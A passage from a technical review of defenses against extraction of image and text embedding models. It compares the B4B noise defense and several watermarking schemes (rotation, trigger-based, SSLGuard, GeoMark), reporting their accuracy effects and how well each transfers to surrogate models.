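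B4B also applies a different secret transformation to each account's embeddings, so an attacker can't simply pool answers from several accounts. One option is a random affine map, which combines a linear map with a constant shift. If the map is invertible, a linear probe can compensate for it. On CIFAR-10, this map alone lowered a customer's accuracy from 90.41% to 90.24%. Converting the embeddings to binary codes was harder for an attacker to undo but lowered accuracy to 88.78%.

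The table shows accuracy without B4B, then with it. The victim was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the surrogates were trained with InfoNCE. LAION is a large collection of web images.

| User | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 90.4% / 90.2% | 75.5% / 75.0% | 91.2% / 91.7% |
| Attacker, 50,000 ImageNet queries | 65.2% / 35.7% | 63.1% / 19.7% | 88.5% / 70.0% |
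| Attacker, 100,000 ImageNet queries | 68.1% / 12.0% | 61.5% / 20.0% | 89.0% / 69.6% |
| Attacker, 100,000 LAION queries | 64.9% / 41.0% | 59.0% / 34.4% | 84.5% / 72.9% |

The B4B defense barely affected customers but made the surrogates much worse. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of ImageNet queries lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 35.7% to 12.0%, because B4B added more noise as the queries covered more of the embedding space. Surrogate accuracy was 39.6% when the attacker split 100,000 queries between two accounts and 26.6% with six accounts.

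The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. Of the eight undefended scores the team reports for ImageNet queries, including two on STL-10, seven are identical to those in Dziedzic and colleagues' 2022 paper, so the team may have reused the old results. If so, differences in training could explain part of the gap. The team also didn't test regression surrogates, which may respond differently to zero-mean noise.

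Each customer in the test had one narrow dataset, but a photo archive or a search company might legitimately send images as varied as an attacker's. At 80% coverage, B4B would add noise with a standard deviation of 1, twice the level at which classifiers did no better than guessing. A provider would have to either exempt such customers or give them useless embeddings.

### Whether watermarks pass to surrogates

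A watermark can help an owner show that a suspect model is a copy, but it doesn't stop extraction. The owner gives the encoder or its outputs a secret property that an independently trained model is unlikely to have. This works only if the surrogate learns the property during training, which may depend on the loss used.

Dziedzic and colleagues trained an encoder so that its embeddings revealed whether someone had rotated an image by less or more than 180 degrees. They applied the encoder's rotation predictor to surrogates' embeddings. The predictor scores about 50% on an independent model's embeddings. The table shows its scores on surrogates after 50,000 queries.

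| Query images | MSE | Soft nearest neighbour | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 58.8% | 57.1% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 61.0% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR-10, augmented with rotations | 76.5% | 78.5% | 63.2% |

The watermark passed to all the surrogates, though weakly in most cases. Even a score of 60% is very unlikely to arise by chance over many images. The choice of training loss mattered only when the queries included rotated images, which made the watermark much stronger under MSE and the soft nearest neighbour loss but not under InfoNCE. This fits the same team's distance measurements, which put the InfoNCE surrogate much farther from the CIFAR-10 encoder than the other two. A surrogate that doesn't reproduce the victim's embeddings closely may also miss some of the watermark.

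Other watermarks show up only when an image contains a secret pattern, or trigger. Sha and colleagues tested one against Cont-Steal. The victim responded to the trigger at least 99.8% of the time. On three of four tasks, the surrogate responded between 3% and 13% of the time, close to the rate of about 10% for a clean model. On the fourth task, house numbers, it responded 30% of the time. The test didn't include a regression surrogate, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive loss caused the poor transfer.

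The watermark's design can matter at least as much. Cong and colleagues' SSLGuard also uses a trigger, and a small decoder network converts the embedding of each triggered image into a 256-dimensional vector. An image counts as a match if this vector's cosine similarity to a secret vector is above 0.5. For random vectors of that dimension, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of about 1/√256, or 0.06, so chance matches are extremely rare.

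Cong and colleagues simulated an extraction attack while adding the watermark, and surrogates trained with cosine regression then matched on 90% to 100% of the triggered images. Without the simulation, the surrogates matched on none of the images, although they were still good copies. The simulation also used cosine regression, so the result may not hold for contrastive surrogates.

Newer watermarks for text services usually alter the returned embeddings and leave the encoder unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' GeoMark, the service chooses one ordinary embedding as a secret target and five distant ones as anchors. When a text's embedding falls near an anchor, the service moves it slightly towards the target. The owner later checks whether a suspect model also places texts near the anchors unusually close to the target text.

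GeoMark and three earlier watermarks all transferred to BERT surrogates trained with MSE, and tests for the watermarks gave p-values below 0.0001 on each of four datasets. The surrogates' accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of what they reached without a watermark. GeoMark's returned embeddings had an average cosine similarity of at least 97.5% to the originals, so the watermark should affect customers little.

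Each of the three earlier watermarks failed at least one test in which the attacker tried to remove it. GeoMark passed all five tests, but its designers chose them. Watermarks can also lead to false accusations. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt a fifth watermark, RegionMarker, from its published description, its test wrongly flagged models trained on unwatermarked embeddings for three of the four datasets. They didn't test contrastive surrogates, so the evidence on whether watermarks pass to them still comes from the 2022 image experiments.
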